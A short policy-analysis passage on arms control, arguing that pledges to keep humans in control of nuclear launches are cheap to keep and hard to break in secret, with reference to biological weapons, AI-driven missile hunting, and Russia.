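The harm from undetected cheating depends on what the honest side gives up. The United States lost little by abandoning biological weapons, because it had concluded they were not very useful and it still had its nuclear arsenal. It would also lose little by keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, as long as its submarines can survive an attack. It would lose much more by unilaterally promising to stop using AI to hunt for missile launchers if China or Russia secretly continued.

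A pledge of human control also has an advantage over the ban on biological weapons, which states could violate in secret. A state that wants to frighten NATO with an automated nuclear threat has to announce the automation, so it would break its pledge in public. Russia is the major power most likely to find such a threat useful, so a Russian pledge would be worth more to Estonia than another from Washington or Beijing. The pledge would not prevent Putin from making the threat, but breaking it would give governments that had relied on his word, including China's, a reason to oppose him.
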